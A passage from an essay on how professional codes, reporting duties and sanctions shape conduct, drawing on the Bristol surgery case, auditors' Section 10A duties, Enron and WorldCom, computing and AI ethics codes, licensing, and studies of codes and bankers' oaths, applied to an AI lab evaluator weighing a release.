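Most safety concerns are less clear than executions and interrogations, where the professions could name the forbidden act in advance. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England in 1988 and soon suspected that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. In 1990 he wrote to the hospital's chief executive, John Roylance. He later gathered figures on the deaths with a colleague and took his concerns to senior doctors, but the surgeons kept operating. In January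 1995 they operated on a small boy, Joshua Loveday, although Bolsin had argued against it. Joshua died, and the hospital then brought in outside experts.

Bolsin had escalated repeatedly and had better evidence than most people who raise concerns, but it was statistical. No rule specified how many deaths were too many, and a surgeon could always reply that his patients had been unusually ill. The surgeons also didn't need Bolsin's approval to continue. In 2001, the public inquiry chaired by Ian Kennedy found that too few people held too much power at the hospital and that it was unclear who outside was responsible for monitoring the quality of its surgery. The evaluator with a worrying test result on Monday is in a position closer to Bolsin's than to that of the San Quentin anaesthesiologists.

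In 1998 the GMC eventually found Roylance and two surgeons guilty of serious professional misconduct, and it struck off Roylance and one of the surgeons, James Wisheart. Roylance had been working as a manager, but the GMC could punish him for failing to act on the warnings because he was also a qualified doctor. An executive who was not a doctor would have had no medical registration to lose. The punishment came years too late to protect the children, and Bolsin had moved to Australia by then.

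Unlike Bolsin, many doctors do not report their concerns about colleagues. In 2010 Catherine DesRoches and colleagues published a survey in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on how US physicians respond to impaired or incompetent colleagues. They surveyed nearly 3,000 physicians, and about a third of those who knew of an incompetent colleague had not reported that person to the relevant authorities, according to The People's Pharmacy's *Doctors Don't Report Colleagues*. Some thought someone else was dealing with the problem, some expected nothing to happen if they reported it, and some feared retribution. The real share who did not report may be higher, because people tend to describe their own conduct generously.

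Some doctors don't accept the duty to report colleagues. MDDUS's *Don't turn a blind eye* cites a 2011 study in which about 40 percent of nearly 3,000 doctors did not believe they should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. The risk of losing their licence gives them only a weak reason to change their minds, because silence is much harder to detect than a doctor's absence from an execution. A hospital may never learn that one of its doctors had doubts about a colleague and kept quiet.

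### Why refusal worked when it did

A clear prohibition helped doctors act together. The president of the anaesthesiologists' society could write to 40,000 people telling them to stay away from executions, and each of them knew what that meant. Nobody could have sent a similar letter about the surgery at Bristol, because doctors would first have had to agree on whether it was unsafe.

The evidence that a credible sanction matters is more mixed. In North Carolina, doctors stayed away from executions while the medical board was threatening their licences, and the state told a court that the threat was the reason. But in California and Missouri, doctors refused without any realistic threat to their licences. Professional disapproval seems to be enough to deter most doctors. Institutions look for the few who would agree anyway, and a sanction matters more for them.

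The doctors' refusals mattered mostly because substitutes were scarce, and the doctors' skill alone did not make them scarce. California was ready to use the warden, and needed an anaesthesiologist only because a judge had insisted on someone with the right training. Missouri's problem eased once an appeals court accepted less training. A refusal remained effective only if somebody with authority over the institution required a member of the profession, and kept requiring one after officials complained that they couldn't find any.

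## How do accountants' duties reach the companies they audit?

American law requires every company listed on a stock exchange to publish audited accounts every year. Only a registered accounting firm may sign the audit opinion, which states whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances under the accounting rules. This requirement is similar to the one that stopped California's executions, where a judge insisted on someone with medical training.

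Without an auditor's opinion, a company can't complete its annual report and may eventually lose its listing. Auditors who think a number is wrong can therefore act without persuading the chief executive. They can refuse to sign until the company changes it, or describe the problem in the opinion, where investors will read it.

Companies' need for an auditor's signature was clear in 2002. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, stopped auditing listed companies that August. Companies filed about 2,800 auditor-change notices that fiscal year, roughly half of them because they had to replace Andersen, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's investigative agency, now called the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

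A listed company that dislikes its auditor's answer can look for another firm, much as the Canadian crane company found another engineer. But it must publicly report the change to its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), within days, and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor over accounting.

### Section 10A, step by step

In 1995 Congress gave auditors a duty to report as well, in Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. It covers any "illegal act", which the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1* defines as a breach of any law or binding regulation. The procedure runs as follows:

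1. An auditor comes across information suggesting that the client has broken the law, or may have. The firm must determine whether an illegal act is likely and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the firm tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The firm assesses the company's response. It must report directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure is likely to justify a non-standard opinion or the firm's resignation.
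4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC, and it must send the firm a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the firm has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. The firm may choose to resign at this point, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday, the day before the AI evaluator's Thursday release. But the earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so an auditor that spends months deciding whether an illegal act is likely may never trigger the reporting deadlines.

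The rule on resignation is well designed because an auditor who resigns at the last step has to hand over what she knows. An employee who quits in protest often takes that knowledge with her and leaves the danger in place. The law also makes reporting safer than silence, since nobody can bring a private lawsuit over the findings in a report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. The reports are confidential, so a firm can describe the problem fully without alarming the stock market.

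However, Section 10A puts the duty on the accounting firm, not on the individual auditor. A junior auditor who spots a forged invoice reports it to her superiors at the firm, and the partners evaluate it. The partners have a personal stake, because the SEC can also fine anyone who caused the firm's failure to report.

### The international standard asks for judgment

A much weaker international standard covers accountants who work for the company itself, whom Section 10A does not cover. It comes from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes a code of ethics that professional bodies in many countries use. The standard, on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR), took effect in July 2017, according to IESBA. It covers laws on data protection, the environment, and public health and safety, as well as accounting.

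The current text, published by IESBA (2025), asks different things of different accountants:

| | Auditor | Senior accountant employed by the company | Other accountant employed by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell inside the company | Management and, where appropriate, the board | Her superior, and she must take steps to inform the board | Her superior, or the next level up if the superior seems to be involved |
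| After telling them | Must assess the response and decide whether the public interest requires more | The same | No further duty |
| Telling an authority when no law requires it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Keeping a written record | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged |

This code defines a senior accountant as someone with significant influence over the company's resources, such as a finance director. She is expected to do more than other accountants because she has more power to act.

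Under the code, an accountant might go to an authority if, for example, the company is likely to sell products "harmful to public health or safety". She should also consider whether any authority could act on the information, and whether the law would protect her from retaliation. This is fair to the accountant, but it gives her less reason to report where legal protection is weak. Even if she has reason to believe that an illegal act is imminent and would cause substantial harm, the code only requires her to decide whether to report it. The standard doesn't apply if the harmful product is legal.

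NOCLAR's rules are stricter when a client replaces its auditor. If the proposed successor asks, an auditor who withdrew over a suspected breach must share the relevant facts, even if the client refuses permission, unless the law forbids it.

IESBA's *Responding to NOCLAR Basis for Conclusions* reports that the board published its first draft in 2012, and that most of the groups it consulted had "significant concerns" about whether the proposals could work. That may be why the final standard leaves so much to judgment.

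### Why auditors file so few reports

Auditors and boards have rarely used Section 10A. GAO counted 29 reports between 1996, when the duty took effect, and May 2003. The SEC was still investigating ten of the companies and had brought actions against eight. It had closed the other eleven reports without formal action, sometimes because the company had corrected the problem. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2003).

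Later figures are less precise, partly because the reports are confidential. When Francine (2012), a writer on auditing, asked for yearly counts from 2007 onwards, the SEC refused. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission “Rule 10A-1”* gives an average of about five reports a year over the rule's first 15 years. Its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) puts the number at fewer than ten a year. The SEC had let the rule's paperwork approval lapse in 2021 because there were so few reports.

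A low count could mean that companies obey the law because they expect their auditors to report them. It could also mean that companies correct problems once an auditor raises them, or that auditors see problems and keep quiet.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main membership body, told GAO that the most likely reason for so few reports was that companies quietly fixed problems when warned. The law's design supports this explanation, because a report goes to the SEC only after managers and directors have failed to act. The SEC also thinks the rule gives auditors "additional leverage" over managers, which is plausible because a finance director who knows that the SEC will hear about a problem within two days has a good reason to fix it.

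But quiet correction can't be the whole explanation. SEC officials suggested in GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) that auditors sometimes decided no report was required, though the accountants' institute disagreed. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts, and five had ended in suspensions of one to ten years.

The SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in a single year, and about 23 percent of them, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. By comparison, the SEC received 23 Section 10A reports in almost three and a half years. Many of the accounting and auditing cases probably didn't meet the threshold for a report, but it is unlikely that auditors had noticed every serious one and persuaded the company to fix it.

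Some auditors may have kept quiet, but others never noticed anything. *Why can't top auditors find fraud?* (Foley, 2024) cites figures showing that external auditors uncover only about 4 percent of workplace fraud. In 2011 the SEC punished Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers over their audits of Satyam, an Indian company that had committed a large fraud. Francine points out that the SEC charged them with failing to carry out procedures that could have detected the fraud, not with failing to report it. A duty to report gives an auditor no reason to look harder, and perhaps some reason not to, which is why Section 10A also requires audits to include procedures for detecting illegal acts.

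To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often auditors get managers to correct illegal acts, and the SEC's counts leave those cases out. Without them I have little confidence in my best guess, but the available figures fit a mixture of quiet correction and missed fraud better than they fit widespread deterrence.

### Enron and WorldCom had the same auditor

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts, and Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents as investigators began looking into the company, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm remained by then.

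Andersen had a signature that Enron needed and a legal duty to report illegal acts. Neither protected investors, because the firm accepted the accounting.

Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company that paid other carriers to use their networks. These "line costs" were its largest expense, as BTW Media explains. Managers made the company look more profitable by recording some line costs as long-term investments, which spread the expense over many years. According to the SEC, WorldCom's improper accounting overstated its income by about $9 billion between 1999 and early 2002.

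This time the company's own employees caught the fraud. Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's vice president for internal audit, led the team that checked the company's books. In the spring of 2002, she and her team found large entries with no proper support. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to delay, but she went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee, and to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as WorldCom's auditor. Within weeks the board had fired Sullivan and disclosed the fraud. The Justice Department evidently considered Cooper and Bobbitt important to its investigation, because it asked a U.S. House committee not to call them to testify that summer.

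WorldCom had been uncooperative in giving Andersen important material. But the board's investigators, who examined why the auditors had missed the fraud, concluded in *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) that Andersen should at least have alerted the audit committee, according to CBS News. An auditor who can't see the records can refuse to give an opinion, so Andersen was in a stronger position than Cooper to demand them.

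Cooper didn't sign the audit opinion, so she had no signature to withhold. She succeeded by escalating, as Stephen Bolsin had tried to do at the Bristol hospital, but she had several advantages over him. The accounting rules left Sullivan much less room to argue than the Bristol surgeons had. Bobbitt was a director and did not report to Sullivan. WorldCom would also soon need KPMG's signature, so the board could not just wait for Cooper to give up.

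### The client pays the auditor

Andersen's failures drew attention to the old conflict of interest created when a company pays the firm that checks its accounts. An auditor who refuses to sign off on the accounts may lose the client. Before 2002, the firm could lose much more than the audit fee, because accounting firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited. Even an honest partner in that position can go wrong by finding a doubtful entry slightly more acceptable than she would if someone else were paying.

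Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created an outside regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in place of a system in which the profession largely supervised itself. It also amended Section 10A:

- An audit committee made up of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, and settles its disagreements with management.
- The auditor may not sell the same client bookkeeping, valuations, internal audits, legal advice or several other services. The audit committee must approve most other work in advance.
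- The lead partner and the reviewing partner must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.
- The audit committee must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting.

The Act also required chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' accounts, and it protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. Certification puts a duty on the person who makes the final decision, which a code for practitioners alone would not do.

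The client still pays the auditor, though. Congress could have had a regulator choose the auditors and collect their fees, but it left hiring and paying them to the company's directors. A year later Dingell was still complaining about conflicts of interest, quoting a *Fortune* article that called the potential for them "omnipresent". Section 10A reports didn't become much more common after the reforms, although better audits could have reduced the need for them.

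OpenAI's chief executive picks its Safety Advisory Group, much as managers picked their companies' auditors until Congress ended that arrangement. The comparison is loose because the group can only advise on releases. But a lab could adopt the main reform fairly easily by having independent directors choose its advisory group and settle the group's disputes with management.

### What the model depends on

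Auditors work with detailed accounting rules that predate any dispute. They are much less sure of themselves with laws on how a company operates, as opposed to how it keeps its accounts. The US auditing standard presumes that auditors lack a "sufficient basis for recognizing possible violations" of these laws, according to Sidley's *PCAOB Closes Comment Period on Proposal to Expand Auditor Responsibility* (2023).

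The PCAOB (2023) proposed widening auditors' responsibilities, including by requiring them to identify every law whose breach could materially affect the accounts. Audit firms criticised the project, and the regulator set it aside in November 2024 (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). The PCAOB has since asked the public whether to revive the project (Thomson Reuters, 2026, *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time*).

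If auditors struggle to recognise breaches of environmental law, they are unlikely to be good judges of an AI model's safeguards. The evaluator has the right expertise and, as an employee, probably better access to the evidence than any outsider. But she lacks an agreed rule, set by someone other than her employer, for how dangerous a result has to be before it stops a release.

The model also depends on the regulator using its power when it receives a report. By early December 2025 the SEC had brought 20 enforcement actions that year over financial reporting and audit failures, compared with an annual average of 79 since 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025). It attributes the drop to new priorities, departing staff and a long government shutdown. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 audit cases under its previous chair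 and five under the acting chair who took over in July, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Auditors still had the same duty under Section 10A, but finance directors had less reason to fear the consequences of a report.

Finally, signers have to face consequences for a false signature. The suspensions before 2003 threatened individual auditors' careers. Yet when Francine asked about actions against auditors for failing to report under Section 10A between January 2007 and September 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis, the SEC found no records of any. Andersen's collapse was a far harsher penalty, but thousands of people who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs. It also left listed companies with four large firms to choose from instead of five, so a regulator would think hard before putting another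 one out of business.

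## What do computing and machine-learning codes require, and whom do they bind?

Section 10A specifies whom auditors must tell about an illegal act, and in what order. The AI evaluator with Monday's test result has no such statute, but she may well belong to a professional society with a code of ethics.

### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society for people who work in computing. Its current code (ACM, 2018) gives them an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm", so they don't need proof before reporting. If their leaders don't reduce the risk, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after careful thought, because a misguided report can also do harm.

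Under the same code, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". The lab could go ahead with Thursday's release and still comply by promising to keep testing the model afterwards.

ACM's code is weaker on refusing work. Under it, a professional's own ethical judgment should be the "final guide" to whether she takes on an assignment, which allows her to refuse but doesn't require it.

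Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) agree to hold public safety "paramount", the same wording used by the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), and to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Unlike NSPE's code, IEEE's has no rule for an engineer whose employer overrules her, and it doesn't specify who should receive the disclosure.

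In 1999 ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published a joint code for software engineers, which is stricter about approvals. Under this *Code of Ethics*, engineers may "approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe". At Thiokol, this would have put the burden of proof back on the managers who wanted to launch. The code also bars managers from asking engineers to breach it, or from punishing anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project.

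But the evaluator tests the model, and somebody else approves it. Her clearest duty under the joint code is to disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities". Because the joint code has "or" where NSPE's has "and", she has arguably met this duty once she has told her manager.

The code of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, contains the same reporting duty as ACM's, almost word for word, and applies it to "an AI professional". The code of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, applies to research submitted to the conference. It covers how researchers treat data and human participants, and what harm their results could do.

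| Code | Who is covered | Required | Encouraged or left to judgment | Who receives a report | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | All computing professionals, though ACM disciplines only members | Reporting signs of harmful risks | Refusing work; whistleblowing if leaders don't act | "Appropriate parties" | Expulsion from ACM |
| IEEE | IEEE members | Promptly disclosing dangers to the public | Helping colleagues to follow the code | Not specified for dangers | Expulsion from IEEE |
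| Joint software engineering code | Anyone who claims or hopes to be a software engineer | Approving only software believed to be safe; disclosing dangers | How far each duty applies, since all hold "as appropriate" | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | None in the code |
| AAAI | AI professionals | Reporting signs of harmful risks | Going further if leaders don't act | The organisation's leaders first | Loss of membership, under AAAI's rules for events |
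| NeurIPS | People who submit research | Following the code's rules on research | Adding safeguards before releasing models that are easy to misuse | Conference organisers | Rejection of the paper |

Under ACM's code, members should keep an employer's secrets unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code. Even then, they may disclose it only to appropriate authorities. If a lab skips a test that its safety framework requires, evidence of the omission falls under the exception, because the framework is one of the organisation's own rules. The exception less clearly covers a frightening result from a test that the lab ran properly. The exception is only in ACM's code, and a member's employment contract may not have one.

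### Expulsion doesn't cost anyone their job

If the evaluator's manager belongs to ACM and orders her to leave the result out of her report, she has good grounds for a complaint, because deliberately misleading claims violate the code.

Under ACM's procedure in 2022, the chair of its ethics committee could decline her complaint at once. One listed reason for declining was that another organisation had "a more substantial interest" in the dispute, and the lab would surely qualify. If the chair took the case, ACM aimed to finish a preliminary inquiry within six months. A contested case could then go to a hearing before ACM's council, where any penalty needed approval from three-quarters of all members. ACM has since changed how it handles appeals.

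If ACM ruled against the manager, it could expel him, but he would keep his job and his authority over the evaluator. By then the model would have been on sale for months. By contrast, a doctor whom the General Medical Council strikes off can no longer practise medicine in the UK.

IEEE's process has the same weakness. IEEE (2022) lets anyone file a complaint against a member, normally within five years, but a finding of misconduct requires a two-thirds vote from both a hearing board and the board of directors. The penalties are censure, loss of a senior grade, suspension and expulsion.

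Lesser penalties can hurt some people more than expulsion does. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, lists bans from attending events, organising conferences and receiving awards as possible penalties. A young academic who needs to present papers and meet colleagues would fear these bans. They would matter much less to an executive deciding whether to release a model, who may not belong to ACM.

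IEEE can also help an engineer whose livelihood is at risk because she followed its code. She can ask its ethics committee for support, and the board may publish findings in her favour or back her in court on the ethical principle. In the 1970s IEEE filed a court brief supporting three engineers whom BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, had fired after they raised concerns about its automatic train controls. The engineers settled before trial. Such support could make speaking up less frightening, but IEEE doesn't have to offer it and can't order a company to rehire an engineer.

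### Why conference codes rarely reach a release

Professional societies have the most power over things they control, such as publication. In its *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024), AAAI threatens to immediately remove any manuscript that breaches its standards. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 82 new complaints about publication misconduct in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 66 the year before. Resolved cases took more than eight months on average. The people who handle these complaints would have to investigate AI labs on top of this caseload.

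A conference code applies when someone submits a paper, and a lab doesn't need to submit one to release a model. It can publish its test results on its own website and start selling access the same day. If its researchers submit a paper, the conference may take months to review it, and the reviewers judge only what the paper describes, which may not include the product's safeguards. Reviewers can reject the paper, but they can't stop the lab from selling the model.

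Conference codes do apply to some model releases. When a university group publishes a model's weights along with its paper, a reviewer's objection could lead the group to add safeguards or hold something back. Researchers may also learn habits from these codes that they take with them to a lab.

Conferences' ethics committees also do other work. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a society for research on language technology. ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026) describe its ethics committee updating a tutorial and a reading list, helping to choose a social impact award and advising on the licence for a collection of peer reviews. This work is useful to researchers but has little to do with whether a lab should release a model.

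### Mittelstadt's four gaps

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) is the best-known explanation of why AI ethics can't simply copy medical ethics, and it predates all of today's safety frameworks. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks: common aims and fiduciary duties, professional history and norms, proven methods of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

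Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests ahead of their own. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and that companies and their staff owe their main duties to shareholders. Their shared aim lets doctors treat an ethical question as a common problem, whereas in AI the question becomes a contest between interests.

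This has changed a little since 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But the directors don't owe users anything like a doctor's loyalty to a patient.

Of the four gaps, the lack of a patient probably matters least for a dangerous release. Structural engineers work for whoever is paying for the building, yet their code puts public safety first. Under ACM's code, too, the public good is always "the primary consideration". Almost everyone also agrees that a model should not help to kill thousands of people, even though people disagree about what makes an algorithm fair.

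Mittelstadt's point about history is more convincing. The AMA published its first code in 1847, and doctors have revised their standards many times, often after terrible failures. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and American rules on research followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and had no comparable history when Mittelstadt wrote.

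AI labs have had alarming failures since then, including the Hugging Face break-in, but the response to that came mostly from OpenAI itself. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic has to learn different thresholds and procedures, and a disciplinary panel deciding whether she had met the standard of care would have few precedents. ACM's code makes her partly responsible for fixing this, because it says that where no such standards exist, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed".

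Methods have changed most since 2019, when Mittelstadt could say that developers had to interpret words like "fairness" and "dignity" more or less as they saw fit. Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's now contain the kind of specific requirements he found missing, at least for catastrophic risks.

But he asked for *proven* methods, and Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests show that these aren't proven yet. Two competent evaluators could follow the same framework and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

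Accountability has improved for companies but hardly at all for individuals. Medicine has malpractice law, licensing and medical boards, whereas Mittelstadt noted that ACM and IEEE could do little more than expel members. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a lab can now face penalties for breaking its own safety framework, but the manager who ordered the breach has no professional licence that could be revoked.

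In the 1990s, medicine had all four of the advantages Mittelstadt identifies, but surgeons in Bristol kept operating despite years of warnings from an anaesthetist. Mittelstadt accepted that medical standards have not entirely prevented negligence, but the Bristol case suggests that giving AI development the same advantages would not be enough to make labs listen to their evaluators.

### Why the United States stopped testing software engineers

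Americans have already tried to license software engineers. In 1998, the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it could license people. The timing seemed good because ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were finishing their joint code of ethics.

The two societies then disagreed about licensing. ACM opposed it in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The Computer Society supported licensing and later helped develop a national exam. The council that runs engineering exams for the American states first offered the exam in 2013 and discontinued it after April 2019 because so few people took it.

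ACM's objection was reasonable, since an exam needs some agreement about what a competent practitioner knows. But the exam seems to have failed mainly because hardly anyone needed to pass it. Under the industrial exemption, private companies had no legal reason to look for a licence when they hired programmers, and few customers asked for one. Applicants also usually needed years of engineering experience and references from licensed engineers, who were scarce in software companies.

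Unlike auditors, American software engineers got an exam but no reserved act, so the licence was mostly an optional qualification.

### Should AI practitioners need a licence?

Mittelstadt wanted to try licensing again, this time for developers of high-risk AI. He thought it odd to license doctors but not the people who build systems to support or replace doctors' judgment. Because AI developers are so varied, he suggested starting with those who build the riskiest systems or systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police.

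More recent efforts have been less ambitious about regulating individual practitioners. In 2025 ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, introduced a certificate in auditing AI. It may show an employer that someone has studied the subject, but nobody needs it to test a model or approve its release. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced the same year, proposed that approved private bodies certify AI models, but it would not have required the people who build the models to be licensed.

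ACM's old objection to licensing is stronger for frontier AI than it was for ordinary software. Labs revise their safety frameworks so often that an exam board would struggle to keep its syllabus up to date. A licence based on last year's tests could also reassure the public without making the models any safer.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Mittelstadt pointed out that large teams in several countries often build these systems together, that no single person may fully understand the result, and that few problems trace back to one person's decision. An engineer's seal on a bridge drawing works because one engineer can check the design and answer for it. Nobody at a lab can check a whole model this way, though one person could answer for a narrower claim, for example that the lab ran the required tests and reported the results honestly.

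A third difficulty is where the licence would apply. If only one state or country required it, a lab might move the work elsewhere. A licence that every lab's evaluators needed would be harder to avoid. It would also better support the hope that a shared code could free developers from the fear of being replaced.

Mittelstadt worried that professional codes conveniently direct attention to unethical individuals and away from companies and their business models. He wrote that developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them", and therefore recommended regulating organisations as well as licensing people. Senate Bill 53 regulates organisations but does not license people.

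## Do codes, oaths and reporting channels change conduct?

ACM can't do much to a member who ignores its code, but the code could still matter if reading it led people to decide differently. ACM says it intends the code as "a basis for ethical decision making". Researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether it works as one.

### Showing developers the ACM code

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a link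 to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes (short descriptions of a dilemma at work) and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from questions programmers posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, and so were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

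With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. On the vignette about a responsibility to report, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code and 59 percent of those who didn't chose the same action, and the students' answers differed in the same direction. The difference may be due to chance, but a real effect of 12 points would be worthwhile.

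The control group had also just heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a vaguer appeal to good behaviour, and both may have had some effect. Participants said what they would do in an invented company, where their choices could not get them fired. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that intentions are only a stand-in for behaviour. They cite six earlier studies of other groups, such as managers, in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two in which a code had no significant effect.

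I conclude from this that giving a developer the ACM code probably has little immediate effect on their decisions. But a questionnaire can't reproduce the experience of spending years in a profession whose members discuss their code and sometimes lose their licences for breaking it.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, whereas some of the other students had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases might work better than a code. But the researchers didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. Murphy-Hill still thought it "admirable" for ACM to keep its code up to date, according to NC State (2018).

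### Having a code and enforcing it

In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño published a meta-analysis that statistically pooled more than 30 years of research on why people make unethical choices at work. They examined the existence of an ethics code separately from its enforcement. Strong enforcement was associated with less unethical behaviour, but the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect.

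A link between enforcement and good behaviour makes sense if employees judge a code by what happens to colleagues who break it. But a company that punishes violations may also hire more carefully or have more honest managers, so a survey that finds this link can't show that enforcement caused the good behaviour.

In an experiment reported in *Good apples in good barrels* (2020), participants received a code of conduct and then a chance to earn extra money by breaking it. Those who had seen strict enforcement behaved better, but only if they were relatively conscientious. Participants who knew about the code but had no information on enforcement assumed enforcement was weak. An ACM member who has never heard of the society punishing anyone over an unsafe product would presumably assume the same.

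The paper also warns that the earlier meta-analytic finding rests on few studies. Its own result is a problem for anyone designing a sanction, because the people who were influenced were probably the ones who least needed to be. Similarly, states that wanted a doctor for an execution needed only the few whom professional disapproval didn't deter.

### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the banking crisis, the Dutch government required bankers to swear an oath, starting with board members in 2013 and extending to all bank employees in 2015. They promise, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central", and they sign the oath at a ceremony. A disciplinary body can punish those who break it.

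According to Loonen and Rutgers' *Swearing to be a good banker*, the Dutch government had no empirical study to support the bankers' oath. *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (DutchNews, 2016) reported early research in which two thirds of the finance staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it.

People who don't feel bound might still behave differently, so for *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 mystery shoppers to 201 branches of two Dutch banks. Each shopper posed as a customer with €12,000 in savings who was considering a loan to buy an €8,000 car. A standard Dutch budgeting tool recommended keeping €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could afford to buy the car outright, and a loan would mostly have benefited the bank.

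The researchers randomly divided the visits into three groups of 67:

- When the shopper simply described the situation, 31 advisers (46 percent) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings.
- When the shopper first asked what the banker's oath was for, 20 advisers (30 percent) did so.
- When the shopper asked how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, there was no significant improvement.

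Advisers were randomly assigned to hear the question about the oath, so the question very probably caused the difference. But the law required every adviser to have taken the oath, which left no comparable bankers who had never sworn it. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself. Nearly half of the advisers who received no reminder put the loan first, which suggests that bankers can easily stop thinking about an oath they have taken. The reminder mostly produced neutral advice, which is better for the customer than pushing the loan but not as good as telling her to use her savings.

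The advisers may also have feared that a customer who asked about the oath might report them for breaking it. In an earlier version of the paper, Weitzel and Kirchler (2021) considered this possibility and pointed out that the disciplinary body had issued only 3, 11, 24 and 21 rulings in the four years from 2016, among about 87,000 bank employees. The actual risk was tiny, though the advisers may not have known that.

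Before the results were public, the researchers asked 122 Dutch policy experts to predict them. The experts wrongly expected the general question about customers' interests to work as well. They also overestimated how many advisers would push the loan without a reminder, predicting 63 percent.

An oath may work better when people take it just before they are tempted to break it. Prague University of Economics and Business' *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* describes an online experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants could earn more by evading a tax, and most first took one of 21 honesty oaths. About half of the oaths reliably raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one cut evasion nearly in half. Earlier studies of such oaths produced mixed results, according to IESE Business School's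 *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025).

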